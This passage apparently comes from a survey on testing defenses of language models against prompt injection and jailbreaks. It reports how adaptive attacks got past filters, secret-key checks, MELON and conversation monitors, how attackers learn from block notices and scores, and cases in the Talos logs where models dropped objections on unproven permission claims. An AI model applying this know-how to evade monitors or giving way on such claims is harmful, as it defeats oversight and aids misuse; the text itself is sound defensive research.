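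Filters failed because a successful injection can look like ordinary office text. A filter strict enough to catch it would also block a lot of harmless text, as most of the filters already did. The attacker in these tests could see the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, an advantage outsiders often lack.

The last family of defenses relies on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the outside text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign that the model is following instructions in the text. Nasr and colleagues found text that let the model repeat the key but switched its task from judging the mood of a message to detecting spam, or the reverse. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model, although Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

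MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarize in the second run. If the agent uses the same tools both times, the outside text is probably responsible for those actions. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, an attacker who did not know MELON existed succeeded 76% of the time, because some planted text happened to trigger the harmful action only in the run with the user's request. When the attacker had MELON's paper and code, the success rate rose to 95%.

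#### The more resistant cases

PIGuard did best of the filters, but attacks still succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 49% and 64% of the time on three other models. It also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Protect AI's filter reduced task completion just as much and stopped fewer attacks, so PIGuard was doing more than blocking at random. But nobody knows how well PIGuard would resist attacks if its developers tuned it to a tolerable number of false alarms.

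Results also depended on the model. GPT-5 Mini with no added defense had a perfect score against the fixed attack, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Spotlighting reduced that to 47%, the lowest adaptive rate in the AgentDojo tests, although it had not helped the other models. With 80 scenarios, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and the search attack's results varied widely from run to run. Nasr and colleagues ran it once per scenario and expect that it would succeed against GPT-5 Mini much more often with several runs.

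Nasr and colleagues left out a group of defenses that includes CaMeL, in which the model plans its actions from the user's request before it reads any outside text. In most of their scenarios, planted text cannot alter such a plan, so the attack would have been certain to fail. Unlike the defenses in the table, this protection does not depend on a model recognizing an attack. But it offers less when an agent has to carry out the requests in an email, because the agent must read the email before it can plan. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these defenses on tasks where the right actions depend partly on what the agent reads. Several of these researchers helped design CaMeL, so a test by outsiders would carry more weight.

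### Eight defenses under a white-box attack

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, reached a similar result earlier that year by another method. They tested eight defenses on two agents built on small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. In each of 100 cases, planted text was meant to make the agent take a harmful action or send the user's private data to the attacker. The attacker had white-box access and used gradients to tune a string of characters placed next to the planted instruction. Against every defense, the attack succeeded in more than half of the cases on each agent compatible with that defense (two defenses were incompatible with the Llama agent).

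A perplexity filter was much weaker against an attack adapted to it. The filter flags text that is too improbable under a language model, and strings tuned by gradient tend to be gibberish. It caught 65% of the strings from a gradient attack that ignored the filter. When Zhan and colleagues switched to a method that produces more readable strings, it caught 1%. The attack success rate on the Vicuna agent was 24% with the unadapted strings and 76% with the adapted ones. A developer who ran only the first attack would have tested against a strong white-box optimizer and still overestimated the filter.

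Zhan and colleagues also used a detector from Protect AI, whose detector Nasr and colleagues tested. It recognized 61% of the plain injections, but only 1% on one agent and 10% on the other after the attacker included the detector's verdict in the search. Nasr and colleagues got past the company's detector without gradients, using planted text in readable English, so the weakness does not depend on one style of attack.

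The study by Zhan and colleagues is limited because it used small models, gave the attacker full access, and did not test combinations of defenses or measure how much each one disrupted normal work. Some of its limits favor the defenses, though. The researchers tuned the attacks only to control the agent's first action, but stealing data took two actions, and the attacks succeeded less often in those cases.

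### What changes when the input is text

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the move to language models made security problems harder to define, solve and measure. They point to several differences between language and images, each of which weakens some lessons from image research but not others.

Text usually has no counterpart to the limit on pixel changes, so any message may count as an attack. Without that limit, researchers lose the single number that let them compare defenses and the mathematical guarantees that depended on it. It is also unclear which successful attacks matter, since a user who pastes in harmful text and has the model repeat it, for example, has gained nothing. The lower-bound argument against static tests still holds because it never depended on such a limit.

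Text is also discrete. A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be brightened, so a gradient is only a rough guide to which word to try next. One widely used gradient attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable and used one against only one of the twelve defenses they tested. No attack on text therefore takes as little compute and works as dependably as projected gradient descent does on images. Rando and colleagues add that people still found worse failures than automated methods did. A failed automated attack is thus weaker evidence for a text defense than for an image defense.

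Gradient masking has a counterpart in text. The perplexity filter blocked one method of searching for attacks but left the agent as easy to mislead as before, so a different method got past it.

People can disagree about whether an attack on a chatbot has succeeded, because a reply may be vague, incomplete or harmless despite its tone. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two automatic judges to score attacks from the same collection against one small model. The success rate was 83% according to one judge and 27% according to the other. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case, a defense that uses a copy of the judge to block anything the judge would call unsafe. The measured success rate of attacks on this defense is always zero, even if harmful replies get through. The rule that only real successes refute a claim is therefore harder to apply to jailbreaks than to images.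 It is easier to apply to prompt injection, where a tester can often check, for example, whether the agent sent an email.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers are more hopeful. Some think jailbreaks might be a simpler problem than attacks on image classifiers, because a chatbot could refuse some content in all circumstances, whereas a classifier must remain able to give every label. Others think that a complex system that stops most attacks may be secure enough. That depends on what rate of successful attacks is acceptable, and measuring the rate still requires attackers who know the system.

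### Defenses for whole conversations

The injection tests above involve a single user request, and the jailbreak tests involve a single message. There is less evidence on defenses built for longer conversations, and much of it comes from stored attacks.

Song and colleagues built a benchmark of 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. They trained models to write the attackers' messages and kept the conversations that worked on several undefended models. They then tested two defenses against multi-turn jailbreaks. X-Boundary gives the model extra training to separate harmful requests more sharply from harmless ones. NBF-LLM tracks where a dialogue is heading and filters messages that would lead it somewhere unsafe.

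| Model | No defense | X-Boundary | NBF-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% | 18.1% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 71.0% | Not possible on a closed model | 19.4% |

These are large reductions, on conversations that neither defense's developers had written. They are good evidence that both defenses would stop many people who reuse attacks that worked elsewhere. But roughly a fifth of the scripts still succeeded. Both defenses did well on hacking and weapons but worse on risky medical, legal or financial advice.

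The table does not show how either defense would do against an attacker who adapts to it. The scripts continue as written even when the model refuses, and their authors chose them because they worked on models without these defenses. Each figure also allows only one attempt per script. In their main experiment, Song and colleagues found that allowing ten attempts raised the success rate on undefended Llama 3.1 8B from 68% to 94% by one judge's count, but they did not test ten attempts with the defenses in place. We also can't tell from the scores which defense is better, because X-Boundary's six-point lead over NBF-LLM on Llama could disappear or reverse if an attacker studied each of them.

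#### Defenses that separate in longer attacks

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (September 2026) show how much a ranking of defenses can depend on the attack. They trained adapters, which are small add-ons for a language model, on invented stories and advice that illustrate a written set of principles. They also trained matching adapters on similar documents with no ethical content, and subtracted the effect of that training so that mainly the principles would remain. One version of the resulting adapter changes the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), and another changes its activations (the numbers it computes while reading and writing).

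Lowet and Kurzeja compared the adapters with simpler defenses on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. One was a safety instruction in the system prompt. Another, refusal steering, shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with refusing. The table gives average attack success rates, calculated from the reductions they report. The adapters' rates are averaged over three training runs.

| Defense | Four fixed rewrites of each request | 75 random variations | One message, revised after each reply | Two multi-turn attacks |
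|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 76% | 44% | 97% |
| Safety instruction | 13% | 16% | 26% | 93% |
| Refusal steering | 11% | 24% | 4% | 90% |
| Adapter on activations | 11% | 29% | 14% | 67% |
| Adapter on weights | 4% | 13% | 3% | 67% |

The safety instruction, refusal steering and the activation adapter performed similarly against fixed rewrites, and the safety instruction beat the activation adapter against random variations. In the multi-turn attacks, another language model planned each message from the replies so far, using about 20 to 27 queries per goal. The instruction and the steering were nearly useless against these attacks, while both adapters stopped about a third of them. Someone choosing a defense from the first two tests alone could easily have picked one that does almost nothing in a long conversation.

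The instruction may have failed partly because of its distance from the attack. As Lowet and Kurzeja put more text from an old book about horses between the instruction and a fixed attack, the instruction protected the model less, until the model did worse with it than without it. Refusal steering, which acts on every word, still worked with the added text but also failed against the multi-turn attacks, so something besides distance must be involved.

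The adapters are far from secure. In its best training run, the weight adapter still let one of the two multi-turn attacks achieve 65% of its goals. It also reduced the share of programming tasks the model could solve from 46% to about 25%, which many operators would find unacceptable. The attackers adapted only to the model's replies. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test attacks aimed at the adapter itself, because they assumed a service whose users cannot see inside it. An outsider who knew how the adapters worked might still do better than these attackers.

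### Do layers of defense help?

A developer might hope to stop nearly all attacks by combining defenses that each stop some. The largest test of this idea is Luo and Han's *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which studied 19 jailbreak methods and 15 defenses. All the attacks used single messages and were allowed a fixed number of queries per goal. Luo and Han picked five representative attacks and measured how much each combination of defenses reduced the success rate on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

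Two input filters, PromptGuard and WildGuard, together cut attack success by 87%. A combination with filters on both sides of the model cut it by 95%, and a larger one that also added a safety instruction cut it by 97%. On two small models from 2026, the same three combinations cut attack success by between 85% and 100%, and wrongly blocked between 1% and 8% of harmless requests worded to sound alarming. RPO, the optimized instruction that Nasr and colleagues broke, reduced success by only 2% even against these fixed attacks.

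The filters overlapped somewhat in what they missed. PromptGuard alone missed 46% of the successful attacks, and WildGuard alone missed 20%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the pair would miss about 9%, but it missed 13%. This calculation is rough because the figures are averages over attacks and models. An adaptive attacker would increase the overlap by looking for messages that both filters miss.

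Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at particular defenses. They considered choosing attacks to suit each defense but worried that it would look like cherry-picking. That concern is reasonable for a comparison under equal conditions, but estimating the worst case, $S^*(D)$, requires attacks tailored to each defense.

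Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still got through when they combined several filters. Their AgentDojo results also allow a more exact check on one kind of layering. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, a version of it with extra training against injections, behind the same outer defenses, so the difference between the two models' results shows what the training added.

| Outer defense | Adaptive success, Llama 3.3 | Adaptive success, MetaSecAlign | Median queries, Llama 3.3 | Median queries, MetaSecAlign |
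|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 14 | 37 |
| Protect AI | 94% | 94% | 22 | 61 |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 95% | 22 | 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 82% | 22 | 70 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 64% | 45 | 93 |
| MELON | 95% | 84% | 13 | 77 |

Training the model made little difference to how often the attacker eventually succeeded, except when MELON protected the model. However, a typical success took two to six times as many queries. Similarly, He, Wei and colleagues found that combined image detectors forced somewhat larger changes to the pictures but didn't stop the attack.

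The two studies are compatible because Luo and Han tested layered defenses against existing attacks, while Nasr and colleagues tested them against attackers who adapt. An operator who mainly faces people copying jailbreaks from the internet has good reason to install the combinations that Luo and Han recommend. Against a determined attacker, the benefit depends on how hard or risky it is to send the extra queries. An automated program can easily send 93 queries if nobody is watching. But Luo and Han note that some providers apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break the rules, and an attacker who needs dozens of tries gives such a provider more chances to notice. Neither study tested a system that responds in this way.

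## Stating the claim and the threat model for a conversation

The attackers in the language-model tests described so far ranged from somebody replaying a stored script to a program with 800 tries per scenario. Before testing a defense, its developer has to say which attacker it should withstand. The claim "Our monitor protects the chatbot from misuse" can't be tested, because the developer can dismiss any successful attack as rare or unfair. "Nobody can make the chatbot write an essay" is false before anyone tests the monitor, because somebody who broke into the company's servers and altered the model could make it write one. Carlini and colleagues warn that without a threat model, claims about defenses are often either impossible or trivial to refute.

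### A claim that six successes would refute

Suppose the developer of the tutoring chatbot adds a monitor, a second language model that reads the whole conversation before each reply and can block it. The developer lists 100 things the system must not do for a pupil, such as writing a particular essay, and makes this claim:

> An attacker achieves at most 5 of the 100 goals when they know the monitor's design, see only replies and block notices, and have 20 turns per conversation and 50 conversations per goal.

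In the earlier notation, the claim is that $S^*(D) \le 0.05$ when $A$ contains every attack that fits this description. An attacker refutes the claim by achieving a sixth goal within these limits. A sixth success that takes 60 conversations doesn't refute it, because it exceeds the limits.

The attacker's goals here are the 100 forbidden tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* suggests that developers find such goals by turning a rule for users, such as "pupils may not have essays written for them", into a requirement for the system, such as "the safeguards must prevent a pupil from getting a finished essay". The Institute also recommends naming the people the safeguards should stop and the assumptions behind them.

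*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists six things that a safety test must specify before anyone can interpret its result. The tutoring claim specifies the forbidden behavior, the attacker's access and the budget, but not the judge, the exact version of the system or the burden on ordinary users. The last omission is serious because a monitor that blocked every conversation would satisfy the claim. The developer therefore adds that the monitor may block no more than 1% of ordinary tutoring conversations.

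Ulurmak and Kurban also want multi-turn tests to state the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker sees hidden signals from the defense, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether success requires one harmful reply or a completed task. It also matters whether the attacker can rewind the conversation, what the defense remembers, and whether accounts can be banned.

### Turns, new conversations and rewinding

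An attacker with 20 turns can stop after 10, so raising the turn limit never lowers the worst case. A result for 20 turns therefore covers shorter conversations but not longer ones. Longer conversations can't occur if the tutoring site itself ends every conversation after 20 turns, but if the limit exists only in the test, a patient pupil can keep going past it.

The same applies to the 50 conversations. Each new one gives the attacker another chance at the goal, without the refusals from the last. Fifty conversations of 20 turns allow 1,000 messages per goal, which is a large budget compared with published tests. *TRACE* (2026) lists the budgets of several multi-turn attacks, two of which stop a conversation after 7 or 10 turns and try at most three conversations per goal. Ulurmak and Kurban advise setting the budget before the test, because a developer who has seen the results can pick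 the one that makes the defense look best.

Many chat programs also let a user edit an earlier message and continue from there. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues treat this rewinding as one of the attacker's moves, along with retrying the current turn and starting over. Rewinding can greatly increase the number of tries a budget allows. Suppose an attack goes well for 14 turns and fails at the fifteenth. Without rewinding, the attacker can continue in the same conversation, where the model and the monitor still see the failed message, or open a new one and repeat the first 14 turns. Fifty conversations give at most 50 clean tries at the fifteenth turn. With rewinding, the attacker goes back one step and sends something else. If every message counts toward the 1,000-message budget, that allows 986 clean tries. If only the turns that remain in the conversation count, the number of tries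 is unlimited.

Rewinding can also remove evidence. A monitor that reads only the surviving version of a conversation cannot detect that the pupil tried 30 other messages at the same point. For the monitor to detect this, the developer would have to store the discarded messages and include them in its input.

### Memory, accounts and bans

Li and colleagues distinguish monitors that have access to a single turn, a whole conversation, or several conversations that the service has linked. The tutoring monitor has access to one conversation. With a longer memory, it might detect that the same pupil has asked about the same essay 30 times, or has collected one paragraph in each of several conversations. (The next section covers measurements of how much such memory helps.) The chatbot's own memory can help the attacker, who may use one conversation to prepare the next. This is one reason to report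 whether everything resets between trials.

A defense with memory needs to tell when two conversations come from the same person. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that the provider can tie conversations to a stable identifier such as an account, but acknowledges that a determined attacker could rotate among accounts. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested defenses against attackers who could retry and could use identities the service cannot link. None of those defenses stopped the attackers without blocking too many ordinary requests. A threat model for a defense with memory should therefore state how many accounts the attacker can get.

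The effectiveness of bans depends on the same number. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, or nearly 700 per account. The alleged aim was to copy the models' abilities rather than jailbreak them, but the accounts would serve either purpose. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic said that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and could replace banned ones. For attackers like these, a ban is a minor setback, whereas a pupil who logs in through a school has one account and may be unable to get another. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* suggests that providers make new identities harder to obtain, for instance by checking identity or payment details. It also cites a case in which Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign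 partly by banning the accounts involved.

A tester can represent bans with two numbers, the number of accounts an attacker has and the number of blocks before the service closes each one. If the service closes an account after three blocks, an attacker with one account can trigger the monitor three times, and an attacker with 20 accounts can trigger it 60 times. If the tester switches bans off, the result applies to an attacker with unlimited accounts, and most pupils would do worse than that.

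### What the attacker sees, and what counts as success

When the tutoring chatbot declines to help, the model may have refused or the monitor may have blocked the exchange. If the product shows a separate block notice, the attacker knows which of the two to work on. A numerical score would help the attacker much more, because they could see whether a rewritten message came closer to passing. Hiding the notice gives the attacker less to go on but leaves an innocent pupil without an explanation. The test should show the attacker exactly what the product shows its users, because a result from a test without notices is weak evidence about a product that displays them.

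Success is harder to define for a conversation than for a single message. In the pupil's original trick, no single reply contained an essay, so a judge that checked replies one at a time could record ten harmless answers even though the pupil had an essay to hand in. Yet if any bad reply counts as a success, the judge would count one forbidden paragraph, which is of little use to a pupil who needs five pages. A rule that counts any bad reply and a rule that requires a completed task can therefore each count successes that the other misses. For the tutoring test, the developer requires a completed task and has the judge read the whole conversation, so that an essay written in ten pieces counts.

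OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* is an example of a precise rule. In April 2026, the company offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get the model to answer all five of its biological-safety questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program ongoing and doubled the reward. The rule leaves little room for argument about who has won, but it is demanding. Somebody who gets four answers, or needs a different prompt for each question, does not win the main prize, though OpenAI may pay a smaller one. An unclaimed reward would therefore be weak evidence that the model can resist an attacker who wants only one answer.

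With these choices made, the tutoring test has the following terms.

| Choice | Setting in the tutoring test |
|---|---|
| Turns | 20 per conversation, after which the site ends it |
| Conversations | 50 per goal, each starting empty |
| Rewinding | Not available on the site |
| Monitor's memory | The current conversation only |
| Bans | Switched off |
| Visible signals | Replies and block notices, but no scores |
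| Success | The whole task completed within one conversation |
| Knowledge | The monitor's design, including its prompt, but not its internal numbers |
| Computing away from the site | Unlimited |

The developer may well object to revealing the monitor's prompt, since it specifies what to look for and no pupil is supposed to see it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the hidden prompt

In 1883 August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, which Petitcolas (2023) gives in English in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*. The second is that the system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later put this more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". The third requires, among other things, that keys be easy to change.

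If a key leaks, the users pick another and carry on, but if security depends on the whole design and the design leaks, somebody has to invent a new one. For machine learning, Carlini and colleagues say that an acceptable secret generally meets two conditions:

- It is easy to replace. If it leaks, the defender has an efficient way to generate a new one.
- It is impossible to extract. An attacker who can query the system learns nothing about it.

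Randomness that a defense generates anew for each input can meet both conditions, provided the attacker knows how the defense generates it. Carlini and colleagues contrast this with a defense that adds one fixed random vector to a classifier's output. An attacker who expects an output of 0.7 and sees 0.9 can subtract to learn that the secret is 0.2.

The monitor's prompt seems to meet the first condition, since the developer can replace it within minutes. But a new prompt, unlike a new key, would overlap with the old one, because it would still have to describe the same forbidden tasks. An attacker who had read the old prompt would know most of what mattered in the new one. The developer would also have to test the monitor again, because different wording could change what it catches.

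It does worse on the second condition. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the software-security foundation OWASP's list of security risks, advises developers never to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control. OWASP argues that attackers can work out many of the rules without seeing the exact words, by using the application and watching the results. This advice concerns the chatbot's own prompt. A separate monitor is harder to question because it never talks to the user, but every block notice still reveals something about what the monitor blocks, so extracting its prompt remains possible.

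The developer can still keep the prompt off the website, which takes no effort and may slow some people down. But the claim should hold even if the attacker has read the prompt, and the tester should get a copy. Even a well-chosen secret guarantees little. Data Sentinel's hidden key was easy to replace, but Nasr and colleagues beat the defense without needing to learn the key.

### How strong should the assumed attacker be?

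There is good evidence that many real attackers don't try very hard. In August 2026 Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of prompt logs that attackers had left on machines running AI coding tools. Most of the time, the attackers simply said they were allowed to do what they were asking about, and Talos found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks. Many claimed to own the equipment they targeted, or described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty. Some wrote standing permission into files and memories that the model would read later, and others split risky work across several sessions and files.

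These methods usually worked. In one case, a model objected that a bulk-mail campaign was close to phishing, then dropped the objection when the operator claimed, without proof, that the recipients were his own users. In another, a model resisted helping someone build a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had supplied the basic functions.

A developer could reasonably design for these people first. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that the threat model of a security defense should realistically describe some adversary. Protecting against a much stronger attacker may cause more false alarms for everyone else, and it may achieve little if the attacker has other options. Talos saw one attacker abandon a model with safeguards and finish the job on one without them. Likewise, a pupil who can't get an essay from the tutoring chatbot can ask another chatbot.

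But the logs come only from attackers who left them behind, so more careful attackers may be missing. The attackers Talos studied also had little reason to try anything clever, because simple claims were enough. Their behavior against weak safeguards doesn't reliably show what they would do if a developer blocked those claims. Some would give up, but others would look for another way past the safeguards, and one skilled person who finds it can tell everybody else.

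Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power. They want to know whether a defense works at all, and they treat the amount of computation needed to break it as a separate question. They accept that a defense can count as secure if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver, as in cryptography, but not if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Carlini and colleagues go further and ask evaluators to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who takes as much time as the best attack requires.

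The weakness of this approach is that it can treat very different defenses alike. If one defense fails at the first message and another after 900, both count as failures, although the second might be useful on a service that closes accounts after ten blocked messages. Nasr and colleagues reported how many queries their attacks needed, which helps an operator tell such cases apart, and they suggest that future work study attacks that use fewer resources.

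The two assumptions support different claims. A defense that holds against a strong attacker also holds against a weak one, provided the strong attacker can do everything the weak one can. If it fails against the strong attacker, the developer can no longer call it robust, but it may still stop most actual attackers. A test limited to the methods in the Talos logs can support only the claim that a defense stops those methods. A developer who reports such a test should state beside the result that it does not cover attackers who study the defense.

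The tutoring claim is closer to the assumption of Nasr and colleagues. Its attacker has read the monitor's prompt, has unlimited computing power away from the site, and may send 1,000 messages per goal, compared with the 800 queries they allowed. If true, the claim covers a pupil who merely says that the teacher has given permission, but not one who collects one paragraph in each of ten conversations, because the developer counts only tasks completed within a single conversation. Talos found that splitting work across sessions was an ordinary method, so the supposedly strong attacker lacks an option that some weak ones have. The developer could count essays assembled from several conversations as successes for the attacker, though a monitor that sees one conversation at a time will probably struggle to prevent them. If the developer doesn't count them, the claim should state that exclusion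 alongside the 5% figure.

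## How an attacker learns from the defense's replies

The attacker in the tutoring claim may send 1,000 messages per goal and sees a reply or a block notice after each one. An attacker who reads these responses can work out what triggers the defense and change the next message accordingly, which is much more effective than guessing 1,000 times.

### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop. The attacker, which can be a person or a program, proposes candidate messages, scores them by trying them on the target, selects the most promising ones, and changes how it produces candidates before starting again. Suppose the pupil finds that the tutoring chatbot will comment on an essay's structure but won't write sentences. If the pupil then asks more questions about structure, they have completed the loop once.

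In a conversation, the model and the attacker remember different things. As before, the model's reply $r_t$ depends on the attacker's message $q_t$ and on $H_{t-1}$, the conversation so far. The attacker's message depends on the goal $g$ and on $F_{t-1}$, which is everything the attacker has seen in this conversation and in earlier ones:

$$q_t = \alpha(g, F_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}).$$

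Here $\alpha$ is the attacker's method of choosing messages. When the attacker opens a new conversation, $H$ is empty again but $F$ is not. A static attack ignores $F$. Feedback can never lower the worst case $S^*(D)$, because the attacker can ignore it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note this in *CoER*, a paper on training agents to resist prompt injection.

*MT-JailBench* compares five attack programs, and its results suggest how much reading the defense's replies can help. Two of the programs write each message after seeing the conversation so far. The other three plan their messages in advance and revise only the ones that fail. With at most ten messages per goal, the first two achieved 67% and 60% of the goals against GPT-4o, while the other three achieved between 18% and 45%. The programs differ in other ways too, so not all of the gap comes from reading replies.

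### What each kind of reply gives away

Suppose a message can vary in ten ways, with two options for each, and only one of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ variants gets past the defense. If each reply reveals whether one of the options is right, it halves the number of remaining variants, so the attacker can find the right one after ten replies. If the attacker learns only that a whole variant failed, each try rules out just that variant, and the attacker may need 1,024 tries.

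Information theory measures this difference in bits. An answer that halves the set carries one bit. The first blind guess carries only about 0.01 bits on average, because it was almost certain to fail anyway. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, give a lower limit on the number of queries $N$ that an attacker needs to find the right one of $K$ equally likely possibilities, with a chance of error of at most $\varepsilon$, when each reply carries $I$ bits:

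$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}.$$

With 1,024 variants, almost no error and one bit per reply, the formula requires at least nine queries, slightly fewer than the ten in the example. With a tenth of a bit per reply, it requires at least 90. Kaneko and Baldwin also offer a simpler formula, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$, for cases where the attacker wants to learn a single yes-or-no fact. This formula can't hold in general, because one reply that disclosed the fact would carry one bit and tell the attacker the answer, but the formula would still require ten replies for an error rate of 1 in 1,024.

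Their measurements don't depend on either formula. They attacked seven language models by jailbreaking them, extracting hidden system prompts, and recovering text that the models had supposedly unlearned. Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about 1,000 queries. Those who also saw the model's probabilities for each word needed about 100, and those who saw its written reasoning needed a few dozen. Attackers who tried paraphrases without using the replies gained nothing from the probabilities. A static test would therefore give the same result for a product that displays the probabilities and one that hides them.

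A block notice on the tutoring site doesn't reveal why the monitor stopped the exchange. A refusal from the chatbot may include a reason, which shows the attacker what part of the request to change. An ordinary reply shows how much of the forbidden task the chatbot would do. Numerical scores would help the attacker most, but the tutoring site doesn't show them. In the example with 1,024 variants, a score that counted the correct options would let the attacker change one option at a time and find the right variant in about ten tries. In image research, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) similarly describes attacks that use scores as generally stronger and harder to defend against than attacks that use only the chosen label.

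Hiding the scores does not always keep them secret. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) cites work in which researchers recovered a language model's hidden scores by binary search, using a setting that let customers make particular words more or less likely. An attacker can also get a substitute score by having a second language model rate how close each reply comes to the attacker's goal. Many automated attacks on chatbots work this way, and some of the defenses described below try to corrupt the rating.

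### Fifteen tries against three models

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) ran a controlled experiment to measure how much an attacker gains by learning from replies. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a model does a job while reading text that an attacker controls. In one, the model assesses conference papers, and the attacker writes an author's rebuttal that should not be able to change the reviewers' scores. In another, the model helps with programming, and its context contains a previous user's password. A program checks each answer for a forbidden result, such as the password.

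Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender in every pairing, five times per scenario, for 945 battles in total. A battle lasted up to 15 rounds and ended when the attacker first succeeded. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the defender started each one afresh, so each round was a separate one-message attempt at the same goal. The table gives the share of 315 battles that the attacker had won by each round.

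| By round | Opus defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one message would have found almost no problems with any of the three models. The rates were still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more.

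More attempts would help even an attacker that learned nothing, so Jain and colleagues ran a second experiment on three scenarios. All attackers had 15 attempts, but half could not see their earlier messages or the replies. Those with the history won 13 of 36 battles, and those without it won none. Opus won 11 of the 13 and GPT-5.4 only two, which suggests that the value of feedback depends heavily on the attacker. The attackers with history also saw the scoring program's output, which users of a real product would not normally see.

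Dingeto and Leeney (2026) found a smaller benefit in *AgentRedBench*, which tested injections against agents that use office services such as email and customer databases. On 96 scenarios, retrying raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single fixed injection. Adapting to feedback added another 8.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −4 to +21, so the true effect could be zero. The difficulty of the tasks may explain the difference between the studies. In *AgentRedBench*'s main experiment, 65% of the successful attacks worked on the first attempt, which left less to learn from feedback, while in the battles run by Jain and colleagues the first attempt almost never worked.

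#### When the defender remembers too

Jain and colleagues also tested defenders that could see the earlier rounds. Opus attacked all three models in three scenarios. Its instructions described the defender as either remembering or forgetting earlier rounds, and this description was sometimes wrong. Each cell of the table covers 54 battles.

| | Attacker told that the defender forgets | Attacker told that the defender remembers |
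|---|---|---|
| Defender forgets | 57.4% | 3.7% |
| Defender remembers | 31.5% | 14.8% |

With the first set of instructions, giving defenders memory cut the attackers' success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%, though how much it helped evidently depended on the task. Nearly all of the reduction came from one scenario, in which the model lists action items from a meeting. Attackers there won 13 of 18 battles against defenders without memory and one of 18 against defenders with it. With memory, attackers' wins fell only from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at five in the conference scenario.

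The attacker correctly told that the defender had memory did worse than the one given a wrong description, so tailoring an attack to a particular defense does not always make it stronger. A tester who ran only the tailored attack would have reported 14.8%, although a cruder attack had already reached 31.5%.

The tutoring monitor counts as a forgetful defender, since a pupil can open a new conversation at any time.

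All of these samples are small, with only five battles for most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender in the main experiment and a handful of selected scenarios in the follow-ups. With no wins in 36 battles, the true rate for attackers without history could be as high as 9.6%. The results also depend on the scoring rule, since a broader check for forbidden text raised the number of successes in the main experiment from 108 to 152. An abstract by Jain and colleagues on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives 15-round success rates of 8.3% to 19.0%, though its first-round rates are again 0 to 1%. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that attackers did far better after several rounds.

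### Why stored attacks miss a new target

Jain and colleagues saved 62 message sequences that had won battles and replayed each one three times against each of the three models. A sequence worked in 67.2% of trials against the model it had originally beaten and in 11.8% of trials against the other two.

In this experiment, attacks that had each succeeded once had a success rate of 12% when replayed against other models, even though nobody had added a defense to those models. The attacks mostly failed because an attacker had fitted them to the weaknesses of one model, and the next model had different weaknesses. A newly defended system is also a new target for stored transcripts, so a tester who replays them could mistake a similarly low success rate for evidence of a good defense.

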